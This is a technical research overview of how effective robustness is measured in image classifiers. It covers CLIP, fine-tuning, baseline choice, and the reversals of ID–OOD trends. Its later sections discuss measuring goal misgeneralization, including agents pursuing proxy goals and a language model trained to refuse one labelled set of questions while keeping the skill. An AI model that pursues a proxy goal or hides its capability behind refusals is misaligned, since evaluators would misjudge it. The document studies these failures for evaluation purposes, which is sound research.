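The way researchers choose test images can also change the shape of the baseline. ImageNet-A contains only images that a particular ResNet-50 misclassified. Models with lower ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while among more accurate models, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a separate line on each side of ResNet-50's accuracy. With a single line, the strongest models could have seemed exceptionally robust only because the test images were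 chosen from a weaker model's mistakes.

### CLIP and its training data

OpenAI's CLIP models departed much further from the line. They were trained on 400 million captioned images to match images with text. They can classify images zero-shot, meaning without training on labelled examples of the task, by picking the class name that best fits the image. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under natural shifts by up to 75%.

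CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, so it was unclear what had made it robust. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested the possible causes separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. To test the effect of language, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained a CLIP model on the images with this text and an ordinary classifier on the same images with class labels. Both kinds of model followed roughly the same line, well below OpenAI's CLIP.

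Fang and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with YFCC-15M, a set of nearly 15 million captioned images on which CLIP training does produce effective robustness. They trained a network on the images alone, then taught it ImageNet's classes using the 11% of images whose captions contained exactly one class name. Its accuracy was 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained with the full captions. The two had similar effective robustness, so language was not necessary for it. They concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from the distribution of its training images.

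They also varied the text prompts given to a trained CLIP model. Some prompts increased ρ, but only by reducing accuracy. Mixing in random guesses had the same effect.

The web images might have helped only because some were very similar to the test images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) tested this using ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white drawings. The researchers removed 8.3 million images from a training set of about 200 million, so that the remaining images resembled the test drawings no more closely than ImageNet's own training images do. A CLIP model trained on the remaining images scored 68.3% on ImageNet and 44.8% on the drawings. The line for ImageNet models predicts about 14% on the drawings, so the CLIP model still scored about 30 points above the line.

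But a training set can lack close matches to a test drawing of a dog and still contain many drawings of other animals. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) examined a training set from the earlier study that had been filtered against six test sets, and found that at least 6.4% of it was still renditions. The researchers then trained CLIP only on a new set of 57 million natural images without renditions, and the resulting models did much worse on renditions. A significant part of CLIP's apparent robustness therefore came from training on the same kind of image, and the test drawings were largely in-distribution for the original CLIP.

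*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the paper that introduced CLIP, had already reported a hint of this. Zero-shot CLIP reached only 88% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and did worse than a very simple classifier that works directly on the pixels. The paper reports that CLIP's training data contained almost no similar images. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP was more robust than standard models on natural shifts, but generally not on the other kinds of test in that benchmark.

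### How fine-tuning reduces effective robustness

CLIP loses most of its advantage when researchers adapt it to ImageNet. Its developers froze the trained network and fitted a simple classifier to its outputs using ImageNet's training images. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 percentage points to 85.4%, a gain they equate to about three years of progress, but average accuracy under distribution shift fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNet-V2, which closely copies how ImageNet was made, but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 3.8 on ObjectNet, a test set of objects photographed from unusual angles against varied backgrounds.

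Andreassen and colleagues tracked this loss during training. They fine-tuned models pretrained on a large dataset on ImageNet or CIFAR-10 and measured ρ after every pass through the data. It rose, peaked partway through and then declined. By the end of fine-tuning on ImageNet, it had vanished on ImageNet-V2, although some remained on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. ID and OOD accuracy both continued to improve while ρ declined, so the models were losing only their lead over ordinary models of the same ID accuracy. Models trained from scratch never had much effective robustness.

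The peak was higher for models with more parameters and for those pretrained on larger and more varied datasets. This complicates comparisons across model sizes, because a larger model could have a clear advantage in ρ partway through fine-tuning that disappears by the end.

At their peak, the models also made different mistakes from ordinary models. Every model in Andreassen and colleagues' comparison group got the same 4.8% of ImageNet test images wrong, but the best of the effectively robust models classified about 10% of those images correctly. This departs from the pattern of overlapping errors that Mania and Sra used to explain the line.

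Attempts to preserve the advantage failed. In one, Andreassen and colleagues kept showing a network its old ImageNet images while fine-tuning it on CIFAR-10. Its ImageNet accuracy stayed at 63% instead of falling to 39%, but the network retained no more effective robustness than it did without them. Reusing the original class labels and changing the order of easy and hard examples also failed.

Later work suggests that the loss is often partial. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) examined five natural shifts and found that fine-tuning on ImageNet reduced the robustness of CLIP models but left a significant amount. This is compatible with the earlier results, which also varied between test sets. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven fine-tuning methods and found similar OOD performance for most of them. The exception was linear probing, which trains only a final layer and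 scored 61% on average, compared with 73% for fine-tuning the whole network. These figures appear to measure overall performance, not distance from a baseline, so they don't show which method best preserves ρ.

### More than one ID test

Calculating ρ for CLIP is also difficult because the usual method measures ID accuracy on ImageNet, which zero-shot CLIP has not trained on. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that the choice of ID test can determine which models seem more robust. They compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, using ImageNet-V2 as the OOD test. With ImageNet as the ID test, the YFCC models seemed more robust because they mostly had higher OOD accuracy than ImageNet models with the same ID accuracy. When the ID test consisted of YFCC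 images, the ImageNet models mostly did better on this comparison.

Each group of models seemed more robust when the ID test came from the other group's training data. A model tends to score lower on a test that doesn't match its own training data, so the baseline predicts a low OOD accuracy for it. An ordinary OOD accuracy then exceeds the prediction and looks like effective robustness.

Shi and colleagues corrected for this by using two ID tests, one for each training distribution. If a model scores x on one and y on the other, the baseline is

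β(x, y) = logit⁻¹(a · logit(x) + b · logit(y) + c)

where a, b and c are numbers fitted to the results. On the logit scale, this is a plane instead of a line. Effective robustness is again the actual OOD accuracy minus the baseline. To fit the plane, they trained models on each dataset and on mixtures of the two, because the mixtures provide many different combinations of x and y.

The plane often fitted far better than the line. In a comparison of ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on LAION, a large collection of captioned web images, the fit explained 22% of the variation in ImageNet-R accuracy when ImageNet was the only ID test. Adding a LAION test raised this to 98%.

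Most of CLIP's apparent advantage then disappeared. The following averages cover ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet:

| CLIP models | ρ with one ID test | ρ with two ID tests |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by Shi and colleagues on YFCC | +2.59 points | +0.77 points |
| Trained by Shi and colleagues on LAION | +5.96 points | 0.00 points |
| Downloaded, trained on YFCC | +5.98 points | +1.26 points |
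| Downloaded, trained on LAION | +22.59 points | +1.30 points |

The downloaded models, from a project called OpenCLIP, are the stronger evidence because Shi and colleagues did not use them to fit the plane. They fitted it to their own models, which keeps the average distance of those models from the plane close to zero. The plane still accounted for about 94% of the average advantage of the OpenCLIP models trained on LAION. The results varied by test set, and these models kept a ρ of +7.49 points on ImageNet-R but were slightly below the baseline on ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

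Models made with WiSE-FT kept more of their advantage. This method fine-tunes a model and then combines its parameters with those from before fine-tuning. When it was applied to CLIP models trained on LAION, their average ρ was still +4.68 points with two ID tests. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from this because it is unclear what counts as the training distribution of a combined model.

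To use this correction, researchers have to know what data each model was trained on, which rules out many commercial models. The two ID tests also have to be more similar to each other than to the OOD tests. Even with a second ID test, the OOD images may already be in the training data of a model trained on a large part of the web.

### A measure that depends on the comparison

A model's effective robustness therefore depends on the baseline population, the set of models used to fit β, and can change even when the model does not. When Shi and colleagues fitted a single-test baseline to ImageNet and YFCC models together, the ImageNet models had an average ρ of −1.57 points. When they replaced the YFCC models with LAION models, the ImageNet models' average fell to −5.05 points. The average would have been close to zero if they had fitted the baseline to the ImageNet models alone, as Taori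 and colleagues did with their standard models. The ImageNet models looked less robust only because the other models in the comparison were better at the shifted tests.

The baseline population also changes over time. Taori and colleagues describe a large ρ as robustness beyond what standard models can currently achieve. If most developers trained classifiers the way OpenAI trained CLIP, those classifiers would become the standard models, and a CLIP model's ρ would be close to zero even though the model had not changed.

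The choice of ID test matters just as much, since it reversed the order of the ImageNet and YFCC models. The right choice depends on the purpose of the comparison. A zoo sorting visitors' drawings of animals benefits from a model that has seen many drawings, and the single-test ρ includes that benefit. A researcher who wants to know whether CLIP's training method is better than ordinary training has to remove the effect of the data, which requires an ID test for each training distribution. Readers can interpret a value of ρ only if the researcher also reports the baseline population, the ID test or tests, and the shift.

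## When the line breaks or reverses

Effective robustness measures a model's distance from a baseline, so it means little unless ordinary models lie close to that baseline. There is little assurance of this in tests of goal misgeneralization, which break a proxy on purpose. Miller and colleagues assume in their theorem that the direction of the shift is independent of what the models have learned. They point out that the relationship between ID and OOD accuracy can be highly non-linear if an adversary who knows the models chooses the shift. The moved coin in CoinRun lies between these two cases.

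### Scatter instead of a line

Even under a shift that nobody designed, ID and OOD accuracy may not follow a linear trend. In Camelyon17, a dataset of breast tissue images, models must decide whether a small patch contains tumour. The training images come from three hospitals and the OOD test images from a fourth, and hospitals differ in how they stain and photograph tissue. Miller and colleagues trained a range of models on this dataset. Among those with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

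A baseline through the middle of that range would predict about 72%, and individual models would fall up to 23 points above or below it. An effective robustness of +10 points would be remarkable on ImageNet-V2, but it would mean almost nothing here because it is well within that spread.

The spread remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs, so random variation between runs does not fully explain it. Pretraining on ImageNet did not tighten the relationship. Strong data augmentation, which trains a model on altered copies of its images, reduced the spread considerably but did not remove it. One possible cause is that models pick up traces of how a hospital stained or collected its samples. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) gives such traces as an example of spurious features, the usual term for proxies in research on distribution shift.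 A model that relies on them could match other models on the training hospitals and do much worse elsewhere.

Part of the spread may also come from the test set. Many patches come from the same slide and look alike, so a model may get them all right or all wrong together, and the test set has fewer independent images than its size suggests. Miller and colleagues simulated this on CIFAR-10 by building image sets from altered copies of a few originals. Using such copies in the test set increased the variation in OOD accuracy much more than using them in the training set. A test of goals that reuses a few scenarios with small changes would have the same weakness.

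A line can also break when no proxy is involved, so the absence of a line is not enough to show that models rely on one. When Miller and colleagues added independent random noise to each pixel of CIFAR-10 images, the linear fit had an R² of only 0.44. R² rose to 0.93 when they used noise that was correlated across pixels in the same way as the images. Their theory predicts this difference, since it gives a line if the shift rescales the data's covariance but not if it changes the covariance's shape.

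### Reversals that earlier studies missed

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) found sets of models on Camelyon17 in which higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. They started from ten networks that the dataset's makers had trained with different random seeds. They froze all but the last layer of each and retrained that layer with ten further seeds for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly all of the ten networks, the classifiers trained for different numbers of passes formed a downward-sloping line when OOD accuracy was plotted against ID accuracy.

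These classifiers had very similar ID accuracies, so the pattern was easy to overlook. To cover a wider range, Teney and colleagues trained classifiers in groups of 24, with a penalty that pushed the members of each group to rely on different features. Over this wider range, OOD accuracy clearly rose with ID accuracy up to a point and then fell. In a study of scale, a baseline fitted to weaker models could therefore predict further gains where OOD accuracy starts to fall.

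Teney and colleagues attribute the lack of inverse correlations in earlier work to the choice of models. A large study by Wenzel and colleagues had found several patterns across many datasets but never an inverse one. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the classifiers from their own results that had trained for ten passes, with all ten networks together, the downward trends were replaced by a vertical band, a pattern Wenzel and colleagues had described for some datasets. Selecting models by ID accuracy has a similar effect. In another study they criticize, the researchers tuned every method for the highest ID accuracy and reported no correlation in either direction. All the methods reached 98% to 99%, so a correlation would have been very hard to detect.

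The reversal is not peculiar to tissue slides. Teney and colleagues report inverse correlations on four of five further datasets, using standard models and training methods:

- On Waterbirds, the task is to tell two kinds of bird apart against two kinds of background, and the link between bird and background reverses in the test images. Models with higher ID accuracy often did worse on the hardest combination of bird and background.
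- On abstracts of scientific papers, which models had to sort into 172 subject categories, the trade-off appeared when the test papers came from a different period.
- On CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments, it was pronounced when they fine-tuned the whole model and minimal when they trained only a final layer.
- On yearbook portraits from different decades, the correlation was mostly positive, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models.

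The last of these is barely a reversal, and on the fifth dataset, which concerns hospital readmissions, ID and OOD performance mostly rose together. Teney and colleagues concede they cannot estimate how common reversals are, but their evidence shows that a positive line can't be assumed without checking.

They suggest that the pattern depends on the size of the shift. Under a mild shift, such as the one from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, most of what a model has learned still applies, so ID and OOD accuracy rise together. Under a larger shift, more features become proxies that fail, and models with the same ID accuracy vary more in OOD accuracy. As the shift grows further, the correlation turns negative, and in the extreme case every model does badly. They describe this ordering as informal. The moved coin test doesn't fit it well, because moving the coin barely changes the images but completely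 removes the link between the proxy and the intended goal.

Teney and colleagues also doubt that scale alone would prevent reversals. If cows appear on grass more often than anywhere else in the training distribution, a larger sample from that distribution will contain the same bias. The larger sample lets a model estimate more precisely how useful a proxy such as grass is in training, but it provides no information about what happens when the proxy fails.

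### Memorized mistakes

In the experiments in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a proxy reversed the line only when the models had also memorized wrong labels.

In one experiment, networks were trained to say whether a handwritten digit was below five. The digits were coloured so that colour partly predicted the label, and some training labels were flipped at random. Every network was trained until it made no errors on the training set, including on the flipped labels. In the OOD test, the labels were correct and colour was less informative. ID and OOD accuracy were positively correlated when few training labels were flipped, and negatively correlated when many were.

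A larger experiment used satellite images in which the geographic region partly predicted the label. Sanyal and colleagues trained more than 400 models and compared three conditions:

| Wrong labels in the training data | Models fit the training data perfectly | Correlation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Positive |
| Yes | Yes | Negative |
| Yes | No | Positive, but weaker than without wrong labels |

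The models that did not fit the noisy data perfectly had stopped training early, had stronger regularization or were narrower. This complicates comparisons across model sizes, because if large models memorize the errors in a dataset and small ones can't, the two groups may follow opposite trends even though they trained on the same data.

Sanyal and colleagues attribute the reversal to memorized label errors. The features that determine the correct label cannot account for a wrong one, so a model that memorizes a wrong label has to use irrelevant "nuisance" features that happen to distinguish that example. The model puts weight on more of these features with each error it memorizes, and this does little harm until a distribution shift changes them.

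Their theorem makes this exact for a linear classifier. Suppose the classifier uses m nuisance features, with weights between τ and M in size. The shift adds random noise of scale σ to these features and, on average, pushes them against the classifier's weights with strength γ. Let C be the largest margin, meaning the highest score the classifier gives to any example it assigns to the positive class. If C is at most τγm, the shift changes the classifier's answer on such an example with a probability of at least

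1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = m(τγ − C/m)² / (2σ²M²)

Suppose τ = M = 0.1, γ = σ = 1 and C = 5. With m = 60 nuisance features, Γ is 0.83 and the probability is at least 57%. With m = 100, Γ is 12.5 and the classifier is almost certain to change its answer, because the effects of many small weights add up.

In simulations with one relevant feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% wrong labels, ID accuracy rose with more training data while OOD accuracy fell. Larger training sets contained more errors to memorize, and the classifiers spread their weight over more nuisance features. Without wrong labels, both accuracies rose. So adding data can move models along a line with a positive or a negative slope, depending on label quality.

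Sanyal and colleagues conclude that a proxy alone is not enough to reverse the line, but Teney and colleagues found reversals on standard datasets without adding wrong labels. The two results are compatible if the strength of the proxy and the size of the shift also matter. Sanyal and colleagues leave open whether other factors could produce the same effect.

### Benchmarks that leave the proxy intact

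Many benchmarks show a clean positive line even though proxies can do this much damage. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that most benchmarks show a line because their shifts leave the proxies working, not because harmful proxies are rare in practice, as is commonly thought. A model that relies on a proxy then loses no accuracy OOD, so the benchmark cannot distinguish it from a model that has learned the intended feature. They call such a benchmark misspecified.

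The consequences can be serious in medicine. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), Koyejo, one of the researchers, describes a model that learned to recognize collapsed lungs in X-rays partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert only after diagnosis. If the test hospital also X-rays its patients after treatment, the model will do well there, and a more accurate model will do better still. The test would reveal the problem only if it included untreated patients, the ones who need a diagnosis.

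The argument depends on when a shift exposes a proxy. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024), states that either the proxy's correlation with the label must reverse OOD, or its signal must become sufficiently weak relative to the noise. It shows that benchmarks with such a reversal do not have a strong positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. The 2025 paper derives necessary and sufficient conditions and finds that accuracy on the line disappears when they hold.

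Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues checked the leading OOD datasets against this standard and found that most still showed accuracy on the line. They recommend choosing datasets that don't show it, and they suggest looking for events, such as a pandemic, that change a correlation without researchers intervening. They also warn that averaging results across datasets can hide the few on which a proxy fails.

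Tests of goal misgeneralization are well specified in this sense, because they are designed to separate the proxy from the intended goal. This makes it hard to calculate an excess. Measuring effective robustness requires a clean line, but according to this argument, a clean line is a sign that the test has not separated the proxy from the goal.

### Reversals hidden in an average

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether failures were present in the existing benchmarks but outnumbered by other examples. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which OOD examples each model got right. Their method, OODSelect, then searches for a set of examples of a given size on which OOD accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with ID accuracy. It gives every example a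 weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights step by step to lower the correlation, without changing the models or their ID scores.

In one test, models were trained on four collections of chest X-rays to detect whether an image showed any abnormal finding, and a fifth collection served as the OOD test. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 test images, but −0.60 on a selected set of 55,000 images.

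The selected 77% of OOD images can have a negative correlation even when the full set has a strongly positive one. Suppose one model is more accurate than another in-distribution, scores 1 point lower on the selected 77%, and scores 10 points higher on the other 23%. Its overall OOD accuracy is then 0.23 × 10 − 0.77 × 1 ≈ 1.5 points higher. A correlation of −0.60 is also compatible with small losses on the selected images, because correlation measures how consistently two quantities move together, not how far they move.

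For each dataset, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues looked for the largest selected set with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower:

| Dataset | OOD examples | Largest selected set | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (photographs of objects) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
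| Terra Incognita (wildlife photographs) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS (sketches of objects) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

Searching tens of thousands of images for those that make a correlation negative will turn up some by chance, so Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues split the models into separate groups. They used one group to select the images and calculated the final correlations on models that had played no part in the selection. The negative correlation persisted in these new models, where it should have disappeared if the selected images had only reflected quirks of particular models. It also persisted, though more weakly, when the two groups came from different architecture families. The result held under rank correlation too, which is less sensitive to a few extreme models.

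They also compared the selected images with other sets of the same size. Random sets kept the strong positive correlation of the full test, so using fewer images does not produce a reversal. The images that models most often misclassified had a correlation near zero, because good and bad models alike fail on difficult images. OODSelect had therefore not simply collected difficult images. The images least similar to the training data, as measured by a CLIP model, often had a positive correlation, so how unfamiliar an image looks is evidently a poor guide to whether a proxy will fail on it.

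These controls make it very unlikely that the chest X-ray result is due to chance, but they cannot show that a proxy caused it, or how often doctors would see patients like those in the selected set. There is some evidence that the set is medically meaningful, since 68% of its images were labeled with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs, compared with 61% in the full test set. No such information exists for most of the other datasets. Wrong labels are another possible cause, because a better model will contradict them more often. They could hardly account for 77% of the X-rays, but they are harder to rule out for 6% of the sketches.

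The reversal also depends on which models are tested. Vision-language models that classified the images without being trained specifically on these datasets had positive correlations on the selected sets, from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues do not take this as evidence of robustness. Either both the ID and OOD sets were unfamiliar to these models, or both were already in their training data. Either way, the proxy that separated the two sets for ordinary models had no special role for these.

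The moved-coin test in CoinRun is a similar mixture, because skill alone helps an agent collect the coin only when the coin lies on its way to the right. Scoring the levels with coins on and off that path separately would show whether skill alone explained a rise in the overall score. Researchers should sort the levels by coin position before looking at any agent's results, to avoid selecting for the result.

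### An example with two features

An invented example shows how a line, a reversal and a genuine improvement can all arise from the same setup. Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability. A classifier sees two features, an intended one and a proxy. In training, each feature equals ky plus independent noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The signal-to-noise factor k represents capability, on the assumption that a more capable model extracts both features more clearly. Under the shift, the proxy's average becomes −ky while the intended feature stays the same.

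The classifier gives weight a to the intended feature and weight b to the proxy, adds them up and guesses the label from the sign of the total. The same calculation that Miller and colleagues used for their linear classifier gives

Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) = k(a + b) / √(a² + b²)

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = k(a − b) / √(a² + b²)

If the proxy has half the weight of the intended feature, the probits are 1.342k and 0.447k. The table shows the accuracies for this and other choices:

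| k | Intended weight | Proxy weight | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 88.7% | 76.7% |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 91.0% | 67.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 92.1% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 91.0% | 32.7% |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 99.6% | 81.4% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 99.6% | 18.6% |

Greater capability alone can raise OOD accuracy, without any change in how much the classifier relies on the proxy. With the proxy at half the intended weight, doubling k while keeping the weights fixed raises OOD accuracy from 67% to 81%. Dividing one formula by the other shows that all classifiers with these weights lie on a line through the origin on the probit scale, with a slope of (a − b)/(a + b) = 1/3. Accuracy on the line therefore holds exactly, even though the proxy has completely reversed.

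Swapping the weights so that the proxy counts for more makes the slope −1/3. Doubling k then lowers OOD accuracy from 33% to 19%, because the classifier detects the misleading feature more clearly. This parallels Ngo and colleagues' warning that a better world model can make a system more effective at pursuing a wrong goal. Capability affects the classifier in the same way in both cases, and only the weights determine whether a larger model looks safer or more dangerous.

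If k stays at 1 while the proxy weight rises from 0 to 1, ID accuracy rises from 84% to 92% and OOD accuracy falls from 84% to 50%. The two features are equally informative in training, so equal weights give the highest ID accuracy, and training only for ID accuracy will push the classifier towards them. This inverse relationship between ID and OOD accuracy reproduces the falling lines that Teney and colleagues found. It also resembles the scatter on Camelyon17, where small differences in ID accuracy accompanied very large differences in OOD accuracy. On the probit scale, these classifiers lie on a circle because the squares of their ID and OOD probits always add up to 2k².

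The line for a fixed set of weights can serve as a baseline. Suppose most classifiers give the proxy half the intended weight, and a new one, also with k = 1, gives it only a quarter. The new classifier's ID probit is 1.213, so the baseline predicts an OOD probit of 1.213/3 = 0.404, or 66% accuracy. Its actual OOD accuracy is 77%, and the excess of about 11 points comes entirely from the lower weight on the proxy. The classifier with k = 2 and the old weights has a higher raw OOD accuracy, 81%, but its excess is zero.

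The example also shows why Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo require a proxy's signal to be *sufficiently* weak. Suppose the proxy keeps a fraction c of its strength under the shift instead of reversing. A classifier that gives the proxy half as much weight as the intended feature then has an OOD probit of k(1 + c/2)/1.118, and a classifier that ignores the proxy has a probit of k. The first one does worse only if c is below about 0.24. If the shift only halved the proxy's strength, the classifier that relies on the proxy would still score higher, even though the test is meant to detect that reliance.

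But the example also qualifies their conclusion about lines. A reversal destroys the line, as they argue, if classifiers differ in how much they rely on the proxy, but the line survives if they differ only in k. A clean line can therefore appear either when the test leaves the proxy intact or when the test breaks it but all the models rely on it to the same degree. To tell these cases apart, a researcher can add a few models that are known to rely less on the proxy, for instance because their training data included some examples in which it failed. If the shift breaks the proxy, those models should lie well above the line. Langosco and colleagues trained agents of this kind, with the coin placed randomly in 2% of training levels.

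The assumption that capability sharpens both features equally may well be false. In CoinRun, even a small agent can easily perceive which way is right, so extra capability might mainly help it recognize the coin. If k rises from 1 to 2 for the intended feature only, and training gives each feature the weight that maximizes ID accuracy, the best weights are 2 for the intended feature and 1 for the proxy, and OOD accuracy rises from 50% to 91%. Greater capability has itself reduced the classifier's reliance on the proxy, so the two effects are no longer separate.

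The measured excess can depend heavily on which models the researcher uses to fit the baseline. Take a small model with k = 1 and a proxy weight of one half, and a large one with k = 2 and a proxy weight of one quarter. The large model has an OOD accuracy of 92.7%. The line for models with the small model's weights predicts 79.1%, so the excess is nearly 14 points. But if the researcher fits the baseline to these two models, the line passes through both and the excess is zero. Similarly, if reliance on the proxy fell steadily with size across a series of models, the fitted line would be steeper and every model would lie close to it. A real change in what the models had learned would then look like the ordinary effect of capability.

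## Separating inability from pursuit of the wrong goal

A baseline for goals needs a score that stays the same when only skill changes. Neither the success rate nor the failure rate does. After a shift that separates the proxy from the intended goal, an episode can end in three ways: the agent reaches the intended goal, the proxy goal or neither. Take two invented agents with 100 episodes each:

| | Small agent | Large agent |
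|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | 30 | 45 |
| Proxy goal | 30 | 45 |
| Neither | 40 | 10 |
| Total failure (proxy or neither) | 70 | 55 |
| Raw misgeneralization rate (proxy) | 30% | 45% |
| Proxy share of competent episodes | 50% | 50% |

If an episode counts as competent when it ends at either goal, both agents go to the proxy in half of their competent episodes, but the large agent has more competent episodes. It therefore looks safer when all failures are counted, because the total failure rate falls from 70% to 55%, and more dangerous when only episodes that end at the proxy are counted, because this raw misgeneralization rate rises from 30% to 45%.

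Let I, P and N be the rates of the three outcomes. Competence is c = I + P, and the intended share is g = I/(I + P), so

I = c · g and P = c · (1 − g)

Increasing c raises both I and P, whereas increasing g raises I and lowers P. Suppose a different large agent scored 60, 30 and 10. Its proxy share would be only a third, but its raw misgeneralization rate would be 30%, the same as the small agent's, so comparing raw rates would not show a real difference in goals.

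The share is noisier than one would expect from the raw counts, because it uses only competent episodes. With 60 competent episodes for the small agent and 90 for the large one, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their shares is about 16 percentage points. Narrowing it to 5 points would take about 1,100 episodes per agent. Very weak agents need the most episodes because so few of theirs are competent.

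### A maze experiment that records "neither"

Brown and Young distinguish the three outcomes in their experiments. They trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a small maze, then put them in mazes with two objects. An episode ended when the agent reached either object or after 200 steps. They tested 298 agents in 276 environments, one for each pair of 24 objects, and ran 100 episodes per pair. In many pairs neither object was the training goal, so the outcomes were reaching object A, object B or neither.

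The proxy share would mean little if agents chose erratically. To check this, Brown and Young scored the objects separately for each agent, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often the agent picks one object over the other, as with chess ratings. For the 108 agents trained without a distracting second object, scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences between objects, including ones they had never seen.

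Those preferences depended on training history. Agents generally favoured shape over colour, and they often kept a preference learned in a first stage of training after a second stage with a different goal. Brown and Young could predict much of an agent's behaviour from its sequence of training goals alone. A comparison across model sizes therefore has to keep that sequence fixed, or researchers may mistake an effect of training history for an effect of scale.

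Brown and Young's scores also reflect competence. They treat "no goal" as a competitor with a score of zero, so an object's score depends partly on how often the agent reaches it rather than reaching nothing. In their formula, the difference between two scores is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the odds. For the small agent in the table above, the odds of reaching the intended goal rather than neither goal are 30 to 40, which gives a score of −50. For the large agent they are 45 to 10, which gives 261. The proxy's score rises by the same amount, so the difference between the two goals' scores, which is the only part that shows which goal an agent prefers, stays at zero.

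The study cannot show how preferences change with scale because every agent had the same 4.8-million-parameter network. Brown and Young also used one training algorithm and one random seed per agent. Researchers could use their design to study scale by repeating the same training sequences with networks of several sizes.

### Skill hidden by a refusal

A maze agent that reaches neither goal may be able to reach both objects but not pursue either. Brown and Young found that agents trained on a greater variety of features pursued more kinds of object, so some "neither" outcomes probably reflect an agent's goals rather than a lack of skill. Testing the same agent with its training goal in the maze would show whether it can still navigate.

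Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a language model in which inability cannot explain the failure to generalize. They put identical multiple-choice questions under two labels, A and B. They first trained a 1-billion-parameter model to answer in one of two roles, chosen about equally often. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob" does the opposite. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers on A questions only.

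Accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%. On B it fell from 40% to zero, because the model now almost always answered as Alice and refused. A three-outcome count would put every B question under "neither", as if the model had lost the skill, even though its accuracy on A shows that it had not. The proxy share would also be undefined.

In another version, the unhelpful role gives the letter after the correct one instead of refusing. This is closer to goal misgeneralization, because a model has to work out the right answer to consistently give the letter after it. Barzdukas and colleagues again found that training on one label reduced accuracy on the other. They also saw the pattern in models with up to 27 billion parameters. Because they created the two roles themselves, their results can't be used to estimate how often such failures arise naturally. But researchers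 could hold capability fixed in tests of other models by asking the same question in two contexts.

### Goals of unequal difficulty

Counting only competent episodes has a weakness of its own, because one goal may be harder to reach than the other. Suppose a small and a large agent each head for the intended goal in half of their episodes and for the proxy in the other half, but more obstacles surround the intended goal:

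| | Small agent | Large agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success when heading for the intended goal | 40% | 90% |
| Success when heading for the proxy | 80% | 95% |
| Episodes ending at the intended goal | 20% | 45% |
| Episodes ending at the proxy | 40% | 47.5% |
| Proxy share of competent episodes | 67% | 51% |

The proxy share falls by about 15 points even though the agents have the same preferences. As agents improve, both success rates approach 100% and the distortion fades, which by itself creates a trend across model sizes. Larger agents will seem to have better goals if the intended goal is the harder one, and worse goals if the proxy is harder.

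The distortion can be removed if the success rates are known. Let q be the proportion of episodes in which an agent heads for the intended goal, and let s_I and s_P be its success rates when it heads for the intended goal and the proxy. Then

q / (1 − q) = (I / P) · (s_P / s_I)

For the small agent this gives (20/40) · (80/40) = 1, so q is one half, as it should be.

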